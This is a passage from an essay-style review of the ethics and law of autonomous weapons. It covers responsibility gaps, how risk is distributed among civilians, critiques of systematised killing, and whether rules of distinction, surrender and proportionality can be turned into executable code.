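- The commander ordered a lawful mission. She is no more responsible for the machine's departure from it than for a subordinate's disobedience.
- The machine cannot be punished unless it can suffer.

He concluded that armies must not use weapons that will routinely kill in this way, because the laws of war require someone to be responsible.

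As it stands, this objection applies only to wrongful killings, so a machine that always chose correctly would never create the gap. It applies to the perfect gun only if somebody must be able to answer for justified killings too. That demand isn't absurd, because the bomber's widow may want a person to tell her why her husband died even if the killing was justified, though here the colonel could tell her. Purves and colleagues also notice an opposite problem, which they call a merit gap, where a robot behaves admirably and there is nobody to praise. Hardly anyone would worry about that, and Purves and colleagues wonder whether people attribute agency to machines inconsistently.

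Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are responsible enough to relieve adults of some responsibility but not enough to bear it all themselves. Simpson and Müller think the comparison works against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight, and nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for the people they killed. Adults who give weapons to someone unfit to use them are answerable for the result. Leveringhaus makes much the same point about commanders who release an autonomous weapon knowing that it may do something unforeseen.

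For less autonomous machines, Simpson and Müller propose a standard from engineering called a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system must be, given what it costs, what it is worth and whom it might harm. If a bridge collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is responsible, and if it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is. But if everyone did their job and the river rose to a height expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make the bridge strong enough for that flood could do more good elsewhere.

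Governments could set a similar standard for how reliably a robot must attack only combatants. Engineers would have to build to it, and commanders would have to use the robot only in the conditions it was tested for. Anyone who failed to do so would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Simpson and Müller admit that nobody would be to blame for some other deaths. If the standard allowed one civilian death for every 100 combatants attacked, and a robot that met it killed that one civilian, everyone might have acted properly. They compare this to a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a few patients. The maker may owe those patients compensation even if it did nothing wrong by selling the drug.

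They have therefore accepted that a gap remains and argued that it can be acceptable. Sparrow rejects the kind of comparative standard this argument relies on. A soldier who negligently killed two civilians for every ten combatants could not excuse himself by showing that other soldiers killed three, and Sparrow thinks the right standard may be perfection when innocent lives are at stake.

Simpson and Müller set two conditions for allowing anything less. The robots must expose the other side's civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as technology can make it. They also have to explain why it is fair for one country to remove its own soldiers from danger while leaving foreign civilians in it. They start with a population of 20 million, each with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, which gives 40 expected deaths. The policies they compare include these:

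| Policy | Effect on individual risk | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | Everyone's falls to 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | For 19 million people it falls to 1 in 19 million; for the other million it rises to 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| G | For 10 million people it disappears; for the other 10 million it falls to 1 in 1 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it does so by making a million people five times as likely to die as before. Simpson and Müller agree that this is objectionable. They think good enough robots would resemble policy G. The soldiers would gain more than the foreign civilians, but everyone would be safer than before, so nobody would have grounds to refuse.

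Whether robots would resemble G or F depends on which civilians they kill. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people live near the road and 500 of them water their fields at night. Soldiers would wrongly kill 20 people, spread evenly, so everyone would face a risk of 1 in 500. Automatic guns would wrongly kill only eight, but all eight would be among the 500 farmers, whose risk would be about 1 in 63. Twelve fewer people would die, but each farmer would be eight times as likely to be killed. Simpson and Müller hold that a risk must be justifiable to each person who bears it, so by their own principle the army could not use the guns. The army would have to know the risk to each group of civilians as well as the total.

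A state can accept liability even if no individual is to blame. Leveringhaus gives the example of Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, an American soldier who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and shot civilians. The United States paid compensation to those affected, although he had acted outside the chain of command. But a military court also sentenced Bales to life in prison, and the families probably would not have regarded the money as a substitute for his punishment.

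By 2016 Sparrow himself was less sure of the argument. He suspected that it depends on a richer kind of autonomy than many planned weapons will have, and that some of them will have no agency and will only carry out their commanders' intentions. For those weapons, a wrongful death with nobody to blame would usually mean that a government had failed to set or enforce a proper standard.

### If the machine were itself a moral agent

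A minority of writers think a machine could one day be responsible for what it does. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats this as an engineering question. Robots that have to tell friend from foe will sometimes get it wrong, and people will blame them. The article argues that, to be useful, such a robot should be able to interpret that blame and respond appropriately. Arkin's simulated guilt is a crude version of this ability.

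Responding to blame in this sense may still fall short of moral agency. A soldier who accepts that he was wrong to shoot the farmer understands what he did to the man, whereas a robot might only become less likely to fire at people with shovels. Sceptics usually say that the robot lacks consciousness. Others would reply that if a robot recognised the mistake, could explain it, apologised and never repeated it, also requiring inner experience would mean requiring something that nobody can check in other people either.

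If a machine did become a moral agent, the case for sending it to fight would weaken. Sparrow argued in 2007 that a robot would have to be able to suffer before anyone could punish it, and that by then its life would probably have moral value. Sending it to war in place of a soldier would then bring no moral gain, because it would only change who was in danger. Arkin's first reason for using robots would lose much of its force, since a commander could no longer send one up to a man with a bomb and treat its destruction as a mere loss of equipment. The army would also have to ask whether it was entitled to make the robot fight. A robot with the agency that Leveringhaus values could also refuse an order, which would deter most armies from buying it.

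A machine that could understand moral reasons and act on them without feeling anything might avoid both results. Destroying it might then be no worse morally than destroying a truck. If it acted for the right reasons, Purves and colleagues would have to withdraw their objection, but the objection that Haiden describes would remain, because something without consciousness would still be killing conscious people. A court could try such a machine and order it dismantled, but if the machine had nothing to lose, this would be more like recalling a car with faulty brakes than punishing a criminal.

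## The argument that violence cannot be perfected

If a court ordered a faulty robot dismantled, the army could build a better one. Some critics object to this whole effort to improve killing. They say that nobody can perfect violence, by which they may mean any of three things:

- People can never eliminate error from war.
- Killing someone leaves a moral cost even when it is justified, and following a procedure does not remove that cost.
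- A procedure that promises clean killing leads armies to kill more people.

Suppose the roadside gun works very well. The first claim is that mud will still get on the camera eventually. The second is that even when the gun correctly shoots a bomber, the colonel must still reckon with a man's death. The third is that, because the gun works, the army will put guns on roads where it would never have posted a sentry. A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

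### Friction

The claim about error goes back at least to the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who died in 1831. "Everything is very simple in War," he wrote in *On War*, "but the simplest thing is difficult." He called the reason friction. His example is a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of his journey easily before night, but finds no fresh horses, then bad roads, then darkness, and is glad to arrive at all. In an army, any one of thousands of people can cause a delay.

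General William Westmoreland, the US Army's chief of staff, hoped to overcome much of this with electronics. *Double Elevation*, by the international lawyer Kalpouzos (2020), quotes his 1969 prediction that an automated battlefield was no more than ten years away. In Operation Igloo White, American forces hid sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos to detect body heat, vehicle noise and the smell of urine. The signals appeared on screens at a headquarters in Thailand, which directed aircraft to the targets. Kalpouzos calls the operation a complete failure. A sensor that detects urine cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer, or from a bucket of urine left in the jungle as a decoy.

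Modern weapons have their own frictions. Renic and Schwarz (2023) point out in *Crimes of Dispassion* that engineers must train an AI weapon on data from the kind of place where it will fight and then keep updating it, which makes the weapon harder to verify. They also expect that engineers will learn from mistakes that kill people.

Friction confuses human soldiers too, so none of this favours them. Renic and Schwarz themselves cite a finding that human misidentification led to close to half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. Arkin never promised perfection, but the claim that violence cannot be perfected does count against people who come close to promising it, such as a panel at a 2024 AI exhibition in Washington. According to Schwarz's *On the new demise of ethics*, the panel's message was that AI weapons would make future wars precise and humane as well as incredibly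 lethal.

### What a justified killing leaves behind

In the same essay, Schwarz argues that people who decide to kill must wrestle with their responsibility for it and tolerate the discomfort of a question that has no solution, and that counting the dead correctly is not enough. She thinks a style of moral philosophy has helped to hide this. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. The facts are fixed, and the task is to decide which choice is permissible, so anyone who treats it as a model of ethics may think nothing is left to trouble them once they have the answer. She accepts that Philippa Foot, who devised the original version, never meant people to use it so formulaically.

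The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. People would find it strange if the driver felt no worse than a bystander. The colonel is in a similar position when his gun kills a bomber. He may have done nothing wrong, but something would be missing in him if he felt nothing.

This doesn't show that the gun shouldn't have fired. The colonel can feel the moral burden of a death his gun caused, just as he might if he had ordered a mortar attack. Claude Eatherly, a US Air Force pilot, had only a minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima but felt immense guilt about it. The moral burden becomes an argument against autonomous weapons mainly if people who don't feel it kill more readily, which is a claim about how armies will behave.

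### People as parts of a machine

The German philosopher Günther Anders wrote to Eatherly in 1959. He thought technology had made it possible to use people "like screws in a machine" for actions whose effects they could not imagine, and would not approve of if they could.

Similar fears troubled Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. During the Second World War he had tried to predict the movements of German aircraft by treating the pilot and his plane as one system. In a 1950 book he warned that when an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" instead of as responsible human beings, it matters little that they are flesh and blood. He also feared that people would leave difficult moral decisions to machines. In 1960 he added that a machine might act so fast that nobody would have the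 information to intervene before it had finished.

Anders thought people would gladly hand over such decisions. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Schwarz explains Anders's idea of Promethean shame, which people feel when they compare their own decaying bodies with products that engineers can repair and improve indefinitely. Someone ashamed of his slow, fallible judgement is likely to defer to a machine that seems free of those faults. Anders called decision-making computers "electronic conscience automatons" and wrote that their users stand aside, relieved and triumphant, and wash their hands of the burden. Keeping a human at every stage of an attack would not have reassured him, because he worried about what part that human would play.

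### Cold violence

Arkin wants to take fear, anger and revenge out of killing. Renic and Schwarz agree that these emotions cause atrocities, but say that some of the most destructive episodes in modern history involved cold, orderly killing. A robot without anger would not kill for revenge, but it would suit an army that wanted to kill methodically.

They argue that intensified systematisation, their term for putting classification, calculation and the optimisation of killing before everything else, degrades both the people an army targets and the people who do the killing. They do not object to every military system.

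It devalues targets by putting them into fixed categories. A category leaves out differences between its members, including some that might show that killing one of them would be wrong. In the Second Boer War, the British army organised its drives against guerrillas like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. It also cleared everyone off the land, including women and children, whether or not they had helped the guerrillas.

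Renic and Schwarz think AI weapons make this problem worse. An image-recognition system turns a picture into numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel, compares the pattern with what it learned in training, and produces a percentage. It may also use data about how someone behaves. A gun might give the farmer a score of 96 per cent because he is a man of fighting age who has come to dig three nights in a row. Those observations are accurate, but he is clearing a ditch. He cannot find out what counted against him or dispute it. Renic and Schwarz expect the problem to be worst in cities and in counterterrorism, where the enemy may wear no uniform. They think the offence to human dignity lies in scoring people this way, rather than in the wound.

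The argument draws on the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain what happens to the people who kill. In a 1973 article, he argued that hostility plays a substantial part in mass killing but is not its main trigger. He identified three processes that weaken people's ordinary inhibitions against violence.

Authorisation occurs when someone in authority orders, encourages or tacitly approves violence, and subordinates stop treating the decision as their own. Kelman later wrote a book with V. Lee Hamilton about what they called crimes of obedience. *The Social Psychology of Authority*, a review of the book, cites the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, where American soldiers killed unarmed women and children, as a prime example. Renic and Schwarz think a computer can acquire this kind of authority without holding any rank. Operators who do not fully understand how it selected a target, and have only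 seconds to object, may simply trust it, a tendency known as automation bias.

Routinisation reduces the number of decisions people have to make, so they have fewer occasions to ask whether the killing is right. It also keeps their attention on the details of their work. With the roadside gun, a contractor labels recordings of people digging, an engineer sets the threshold for firing, a lieutenant enters the coordinates and a technician changes the batteries. All four can do their jobs perfectly without thinking about killing a farmer.

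Dehumanisation deprives victims of their human status, so that moral restraints no longer seem to apply to them. Kelman thought it also affected the killers, who stopped making choices based on their own values. Renic and Schwarz see the same danger for operators whose job is to keep up with a machine. They quote General John Murray, who asked an audience in 2021 whether a person could make 100 separate decisions about a swarm of robots, and whether a human was even necessary. An operator with one minute to deal with the swarm would have 0.6 seconds for each decision, which is too short to consider a moral question. Shooting robots, as in Murray's example, raises few moral questions, so the danger would come from using a similar process against people.

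### Why doubt can save lives

Even with good criteria, soldiers are often unsure who somebody is and whether they may attack him. Renic and Schwarz think this uncertainty leaves people room to reason morally and to step in. That matters most when a rule is too broad and wrongly marks someone as a legitimate target.

A soldier who is unsure about the digger has to keep watching. While he watches, he may notice something the rules don't mention, such as a small boy holding the other end of a pipe, and this may make him doubt the rule as well as his identification of the man. The gun does not fire at 94 per cent confidence and does fire at 96, without anyone having to think about the case.

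Arkin could reply that his ethical governor holds fire under uncertainty more reliably than frightened soldiers do. This is a good reply to doubts about who someone is, but a confidence threshold cannot account for doubt about whether the category is the right one. After the flood, the gun may calculate a 99 per cent probability that a person is digging inside the fence, which is all the colonel set it to check. A soldier might ask whether that still matters, but he might also fail to ask, as many people in Renic and Schwarz's historical examples did.

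### Body counts and drone strikes

Robert McNamara, a Ford executive who became US defence secretary, relied heavily on numbers to run the Vietnam War. His system treated enemy deaths as progress towards victory, which put troops under pressure to produce a high body count. Troops often identified enemies crudely, treating anyone in a conical hat or the loose clothes that Americans called "black pajamas" as a potential adversary. Killing a farmer could therefore raise the count as much as killing a guerrilla. Wayne Smith, an American medic, described the system as "a real incentivizing of death". Nobody ever fully counted the civilian dead, and estimates of all violent deaths, including fighters, range from 1.1 million to 3.8 million.

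Renic and Schwarz's more recent example is the US drone programme. Its defenders justified it as a response to confirmed, highest-level terrorists, but standards deteriorated as the strikes became routine. The journalist Ryan Devereaux wrote that the United States was devoting tremendous resources to killing "a never-ending stream of nobodies". An intelligence source said people tracking a target eventually stopped using his name, and he became just a "selector" to an analyst. In 2020, Barack Obama said the machinery was becoming too easy, and that he had imposed reforms to remind everyone involved that this was not target practice.

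They also discuss Nazi concentration camps, where coloured triangles on prisoners' uniforms showed how the SS had classified them, but they deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide. They say that systems of violence range from the unproblematic to the genocidal, and that the problem is not specific to any one technology. They acknowledge that dehumanisation in the drone programme occurred mainly in policy, and that many accounts describe strikes as intimate and psychologically stressful for the people who carried them out. Kalpouzos cites a study of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators in which 4.3 per cent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That is lower than the 10 to 18 per cent among troops returning from deployment, but it suggests that distance does not make everyone indifferent.

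The examples also fit other explanations. The body count rewarded soldiers for any death they could report as an enemy's. An equally systematic army that counted bombs cleared from roads would have given its soldiers much less reason to shoot farmers. And if Obama's account is right, people inside a system can notice that its standards are slipping and act, though in this case only after many people had died.

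### A law that cannot be coded

Kalpouzos finds a similar danger in the long history of military technology. He argues that armies use it to achieve a double elevation, above their enemies and above themselves. Elevation above the enemy means killing from a safe distance while regarding him as less civilised. Winston Churchill described British infantry firing on Sudanese fighters until "the mere physical act became tedious". Elevation above oneself means treating human weakness as the cause of inhumanity, so that removing people from the decision looks like a way to make war more humane. Arkin's hopes for robots without anger clearly follow this reasoning.

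In his view, lawyers contribute to this when they ask only whether some future weapon could comply with the laws of war. In asking this, they assume that the law is content that engineers could transfer to a machine with good enough technology. He draws on Dreyfus's view that what people find significant depends on their human bodies, needs, pains and cultures. On this view, a programmer who separates a rule from the life in which people use it gets only an imitation of the rule.

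Kalpouzos illustrates this with proportionality. He cites the legal scholar Adil Haque, who says that disagreements about it are substantive and do not arise from vague wording. A programmer who encodes one answer therefore takes a side in a moral dispute, and the machine then presents that answer to its users as if it were objective. Kalpouzos also quotes the sociologist Harry Collins, who thinks the real danger is that people will surrender to stupid computers that they believe have solved difficult problems. Kalpouzos wants the people who apply the law to take responsibility for interpreting it, with the emotion and imagination this involves.

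He doubts that a ban on fully autonomous weapons would achieve this, even if governments agreed to one. An operator who stays in the loop but relies more and more on AI may come to judge as mechanically as an autonomous weapon would.

His case is more convincing about responsibility than about what machines can never do. His 2020 claim that neural networks mimic thought without really thinking does not settle how well later systems might apply the law. He also says that judgement matters even more when soldiers risk their own lives for the collective. By that standard, human judgement already matters less when an officer launches missiles from the safety of a bunker.

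### Systems that restrain

Renic and Schwarz concede that the laws of war are themselves a system of fixed categories. They say people value these laws because human judgement has not been enough to restrain soldiers. A soldier may not kill a prisoner, whatever he feels about him or whatever pressure he is under. Classification and routine can therefore protect people as well as expose them to attack.

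One could try to save the argument by distinguishing rules that forbid killing from rules that select people to kill. A soldier who mechanically obeys the rule about prisoners spares someone he might otherwise have shot, but one who mechanically obeys the rule about diggers may shoot a farmer. Arkin's governor contains both kinds of rule, so the argument would then apply to its obligations to attack but hardly at all to its prohibitions.

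The distinction helps, but protective categories also leave people out, and did so before computers were involved. Kendall (2019), in *Law's Ends*, recounts that when lawyers tried to regulate new weapons between the world wars, "civilians" mainly meant populations in wars between Europeans and excluded non-combatants in the colonies.

People also ran the Boer War drives, the Nazi camps and the body count, so a defender of autonomous weapons could say that human judgement failed in these cases. Kelman's theory may even help the defender, because it explains how people lose their inhibitions, and a weapon has no inhibitions to lose. Renic and Schwarz answer that commanders, operators and designers will remain part of any such system, and that the system weakens their restraint. They add that human soldiers constantly fall short of good standards but are capable of meeting them, while an autonomous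 weapon is not. Heller, in his 2025 exchange with them, said it was unclear whether they reject any comparison of humans with machines or only doubt that machines would ever do better. People's capacity for restraint is a good reason to keep them in a position to intervene, but it is much weaker evidence that they will do so, since the soldiers at My Lai were also capable of restraint.

### Artillery and office work

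The argument may count against many practices besides the use of software. A gunner who fires at map coordinates may know less about the people he kills than an operator with a camera does. A staff officer can move names from one list to another all day without thinking about anyone's death. Jenkins and Purves argued, in a reply to Sparrow, that his moral distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory. A similar challenge applies here.

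Renic and Schwarz could accept much of this, since they criticise older ways of fighting as well. But they claim that killing with autonomous weapons is always systematic in a way that degrades both sides. This is hard to believe of the unmanned fighters in closed airspace, where almost every target is legitimate. The body count was a far more dangerous system, even though human soldiers did the shooting.

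How an army chooses its categories, and what it rewards people for, may therefore matter more than whether a person fires each shot. A ban on autonomous weapons would leave both unchanged. Renic and Schwarz could answer that automation lets a few people apply a bad category on a scale that once required the cooperation of thousands, some of whom might have refused.

### Evidence that restraint erodes

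The prediction that clean killing will lead to more killing would matter even if the weapons never hit the wrong person. Psychologists have tested part of it. In *The uniquely powerful impact of explicit, blatant dehumanization*, Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) used a meta-analysis, cross-cultural studies and an experiment, and found that openly denying another group's humanity was linked to support for violence against it, independently of dislike. Other experiments suggest that dehumanising people makes others more willing to harm them for gain, but not because they seem to deserve it, which fits cold, methodical killing better than revenge.

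These findings support Kelman's view that dehumanisation weakens restraint, but they do not show that autonomous weapons cause dehumanisation. An operator who sees a box around a man on a screen has not declared the man less than human and may not come to believe he is.

There is less evidence about whether precise weapons lead to more violence. Kendall warns that using algorithms to make targeting more precise, for humanitarian reasons, may hasten a kind of violence that law cannot contain. A commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, an essay on an internet forum, argues, by contrast, that states go to war mainly out of national interest, and that any extra willingness to fight would be small compared with the harm the weapons prevented, but cites no data. The drone programme offers some evidence that precise weapons lead to more violence, but it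 is one case, and nobody can observe what the United States would have done without drones.

The commenter is right that the size of each effect matters. If a weapon reduced wrongful deaths per attack by 60 per cent, total wrongful deaths would rise only if the army made more than 2.5 times as many attacks (1 ÷ 0.4). To check this, researchers would need to know how many attacks the army made before and after it adopted the weapon, and whether it had begun to attack less important targets. They would also have to allow for other reasons the fighting might have intensified, and count the enemy soldiers killed, because an army that finds killing easy may kill far more of them than it needs to without breaking any law.

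## Whether the laws of war can be written as executable rules

To keep its weapons within the law, an army would have to put the law into a form the weapons could apply. An executable rule is one a computer can apply to its inputs without further human interpretation. Some of the laws of war are already close to this form, while others depend on words whose meaning lawyers still dispute.

### Boundaries, lists and banned weapons

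The easiest rules to encode depend on a place, a time or an item on a list. A commander can restrict a weapon to one stretch of road between dusk and dawn, and the program needs only a satellite receiver and a clock to check those limits. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose writing such limits into the mission plan. An officer would draft the plan in the usual format and pair its paragraphs with clauses in code, each stating a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. Before each act, the machine would check the clauses and then proceed, refuse, or refer the matter to a named commander. If it lost contact with its base, its authority would end at the plan's limits of area, period and target class. Their worked example is a fictional rescue drone in the mountains, and they leave lethal weapons to a later paper.

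Even simple rules need checking, and the tests used to check them can be wrong. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) encodes a contract for an agent called Fluffy, which must stop at night if a person is within 100 metres, must stay within 200 metres of home, and may use a taser under certain conditions. The rules gave the right output in all five scenarios, but some of the original tests reported failures because they required every rule to return the same conclusion, when the correct output was a mixture of obligations and permissions. An army that relied on tests like these might reject a sound program, and a different error in the tests could lead it to accept a faulty one.

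Programmers can also encode a list of protected sites, such as hospitals, by entering their coordinates. Exceptions are harder to encode. A hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it to commit harmful acts, though normally only after a warning, and someone has to judge whether a radio mast on the roof is enough for it to lose that protection. But a programmer can lawfully leave the exception out, so that the weapon follows a stricter rule than the law requires and never attacks a listed hospital.

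An army can't rely on a fixed list of targets as it can on a fixed list of protected sites. Under *Additional Protocol I*, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A bridge that carries tanks on Monday may carry only refugees on Thursday. If a closed hospital stays on the protected list, the army at most misses a target, but if the bridge stays on the target list, an attack can kill the refugees.

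Bans on particular weapons are easy to encode, although an army can comply more simply by not loading the weapon. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) includes a filter that compares the details of a proposed attack with a list of forbidden ones. Some bans also depend on the surroundings. The treaty on incendiary weapons forbids dropping them from aircraft on a military target inside a concentration of civilians, so a programmer would have to decide how many people, and how close together, make a concentration.

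### Taking a direct part in hostilities

A civilian loses protection from attack while taking a direct part in hostilities. In 2009 the ICRC proposed three conditions for direct participation, in guidance that some states dispute in part. The act must be likely to cause sufficiently serious harm, the harm must follow directly from the act, and the act must be designed to help one side in the conflict against another.

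An insurgent who buries a bomb beside a road meets all three conditions. His cousin who bought the fertiliser for it probably does not, because several steps separate the purchase from the explosion. A smuggler who buries an identical bomb to stop a rival gang's truck fails the third condition, though he looks the same as the insurgent on a thermal camera. A programmer could write the three conditions in code, but no sensor can detect whom a bomb is meant to help.

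Timing adds another difficulty. In the ICRC's view, the bomber is still taking part as he walks away from the road, but he regains his protection once he is home, unless he belongs to an armed group and has a continuous fighting role in it. The gun would therefore have to detect when he got home and whether he had such a role in an armed group. Zurek and colleagues say direct participation is still quite difficult for a machine to identify, but they expect machines to be able to tell military from civilian aircraft in the near future.

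*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten rules of engagement for a military checkpoint run with the help of a language model. They include both rules that a program can check and rules that need interpretation. One forbids pursuing people outside the perimeter without authorisation, which a program can check against a map. Another forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms "hostile intent", and a third requires defensive monitoring if the intent is ambiguous. Neither of these two rules explains how to recognise hostile intent. A car that speeds up towards the barrier may contain a bomb or a woman in labour. The system gives the rules to the language model as text and has a second model check the result, so its designers have left the interpretation to trained models instead of encoding it.

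### Surrender

The law protects a fighter who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, but it does not prescribe a single signal. Soldiers look for several, and each can be missing, mistaken or feigned:

| Sign | Missing from a real surrender | Present without a surrender | Used as a trick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raised hands | His arm is broken | He is signalling to someone behind him | He has a grenade in his palm |
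| Weapon on the ground | His rifle hangs from a sling he is afraid to touch | He put it down to drag a friend into cover | He has a pistol under his coat |
| White cloth | He has nothing white | He wants to negotiate, not give up | His unit is advancing behind it |
| Walking towards the attacker | Gunfire has pinned him down | He is lost | He is wearing a bomb |

A programmer has to decide how many signs are enough. Suppose each of the first three appears in 80 per cent of real surrenders, independently of the others. A weapon that required all three would recognise only 51 per cent of the people surrendering (0.8³). If any one sign were enough, it would recognise 99 per cent. But if each sign also appeared by chance in 10 per cent of fighters who were not surrendering, the weapon would also spare 27 per cent of them. These numbers are invented, and real signs tend to occur together, but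 any threshold involves a trade-off between missing real surrenders and sparing fighters who are not surrendering.

The generous rule suits a robot better than a frightened soldier, because the robot has no life to lose if it is fooled. That advantage shrinks if soldiers are following close behind. An enemy who learned the rule could also carry white cloth into every attack. Feigning surrender in order to kill or capture someone is perfidy, which the law forbids, but one person's false surrender does not remove protection from the next person who raises his hands. Schieman suggests that the ban on perfidy is especially hard to interpret without knowing other laws. A program would need the rules on who is protected before it could recognise someone pretending to be protected.

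A system that recognises a signal of surrender must still judge whether the person is protected. Suppose a wounded man surrenders to a drone many kilometres from the nearest soldier on the drone's side. Nobody comes to take him prisoner, so after an hour he starts limping towards his own lines, where there is a doctor. He may be trying to escape, which would end his protection, or he may be too badly hurt to defend himself, in which case he keeps it. A man lying motionless in a ditch could likewise be dead, unconscious or aiming a rifle.

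Zurek and colleagues give their model a function that excludes any attack on someone who is out of the fight. They assume this function is available, but acknowledge that in practice it would require sophisticated recognition of objects and situations. The rule is then trivial to write, because all the difficulty lies in recognising who is out of the fight.

### What "excessive" compares

The proportionality rule is hard to encode even when every input is correct. *Additional Protocol I* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". In a study of customary law, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck found that state practice makes the rule binding in civil wars as well as wars between states, so it does not bind only those who have joined the treaty.

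The proportionality rule applies only to incidental harm, because an attack aimed at civilians is unlawful however few it kills. The military advantage must be "concrete and direct", which excludes vague or remote benefits, such as a hope that the enemy public will lose heart. The ICRC explains that even proportionate incidental harm is lawful only if the attacker has taken all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce it. A strike that kills three civilians may be proportionate but still unlawful if a smaller bomb would have destroyed the same target and killed nobody.

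The remaining step is to compare civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. Civilian harm itself combines deaths, injuries and damaged buildings, while military advantage might be a hill captured, a radar destroyed or a day gained. People can rank two attacks that differ in only one respect, and Zurek and colleagues note that any commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten. But weighing five deaths against a captured hill requires an exchange rate, and the treaty doesn't provide one. Without a common scale, "excessive" can't simply mean "greater" either. Military lawyers have explained it as anything from unreasonable damage to damage that would shock the conscience.

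Lawyers disagree even about whose deaths count as incidental harm under the proportionality rule. Suppose an enemy machine-gunner keeps firing beside three comrades who are too badly wounded to fight, and a bomb would kill all four. Nobody may target the wounded men, but the text of the rule mentions only civilians, so it is disputed whether their deaths count. A soldier or lawyer can leave that question unsettled until it comes up, but a programmer has to decide in advance whether to count three deaths or none.

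Lawyers usually ask how a reasonable military commander would have judged the attack in the same circumstances. The rule already judges an attack by what the attacker could expect, and this standard adds that sincerity alone does not excuse a commander. It still does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. Zurek and colleagues give the example of an enemy high command meeting in a hotel with civilians inside, or in a museum full of art. Equally reasonable commanders might disagree about whether to attack, and either decision could be lawful.

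Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, an attacker commits a war crime only if he knows that the harm would be "clearly" excessive compared with the "overall" advantage. An attack can therefore break the proportionality rule without being a war crime, and a program designed only to protect its commander from criminal liability would permit some attacks that the rule prohibits.

### One bridge and two answers

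Suppose an enemy brigade will cross a bridge at dawn to attack a garrison, and a commander is considering bombing the bridge during the night. His staff expect the bombing to kill four of the 20 people asleep in the houses beside it. They think there is a 70 per cent chance that the bridge will be empty and only those four will die, a 20 per cent chance that a few cars will raise the total to ten, and a 10 per cent chance that a night bus will raise it to 22. The expected number of civilian deaths is seven (0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 22).

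Two officers accept these figures. For the sake of argument, they also agree to measure the advantage by how many of their own soldiers the attack would save, and to call the harm excessive if more than one civilian would die for every two soldiers saved. The law contains no such ratio, but using one isolates the disagreement about the advantage.

One officer considers only this bridge. She expects enemy engineers to replace it by noon, and thinks the delay would save ten soldiers by letting part of the garrison withdraw. That would justify at most five civilian deaths, so seven is excessive and the attack is unlawful.

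Her colleague points out that aircraft will hit three bridges that night. The three strikes would stop the brigade altogether and save 60 soldiers. He credits each bridge with a third of those lives, 20, which would justify up to ten civilian deaths. By that count, seven civilian deaths are not excessive and the attack is lawful.

Both valuations are defensible. When they joined the Protocol, several states, including Britain and Germany, declared that they would assess the advantage of an attack as a whole and not only of isolated parts. Her colleague can rely on that view, though she can reply that three bridges are three attacks. A computer could do either calculation perfectly, but someone would first have to decide whether the bridges count as one attack or three.

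Calculating the expected harm also involves choices. Zurek and colleagues would include only results with a reasonable chance of occurring. If programmers set that cut-off at 15 per cent, the bus would drop out of the calculation and the expected deaths would fall from 7 to 4.8. The first officer's limit is five, so her answer would change from unlawful to lawful because of a setting she might never have seen.

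If both officers are reasonable, the law may allow the commander to bomb the bridge or to leave it alone. This helps the case for encoded rules, because the program only has to stay within the range of reasonable answers, and the programmer does not have to find the one correct exchange rate. But the range for this bridge is a poor guide to the range for a radar station or a retreating convoy, so a program that used one fixed rate could give a reasonable answer for the bridge and an unreasonable one for the next target.

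### What armies already calculate

Armies have already partly mechanised this judgement. A 2012 instruction from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff describes how American forces estimate collateral damage. Staff first identify the target and check whether civilian or protected buildings stand within range of the weapon's effects. If any do, staff try to remove the danger by changing the weapon, the fuse or the direction of attack, using more detailed data at each stage. If some danger remains, they estimate casualties from the number of people likely to be in each affected building at that time of day and the proportion the weapon would probably kill or injure. For the houses by the bridge, that might be 20 people multiplied by 0.2, which gives the staff's estimate of four deaths.

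The published method does not count people whose presence nobody can predict, such as passing drivers and pedestrians, so it would give a figure of four for the bridge, not seven. That limit is reasonable for a table of buildings, but a commander who treated the figure as the full expected harm would have left out the people in the cars and on the bus.

American commanders have also set a non-combatant casualty value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs higher approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes likely to kill more than about 30 civilians reportedly needed the defence secretary's approval. If the value for the bridge were five and the estimate were seven, the local commander would have to refer the decision to a senior officer.

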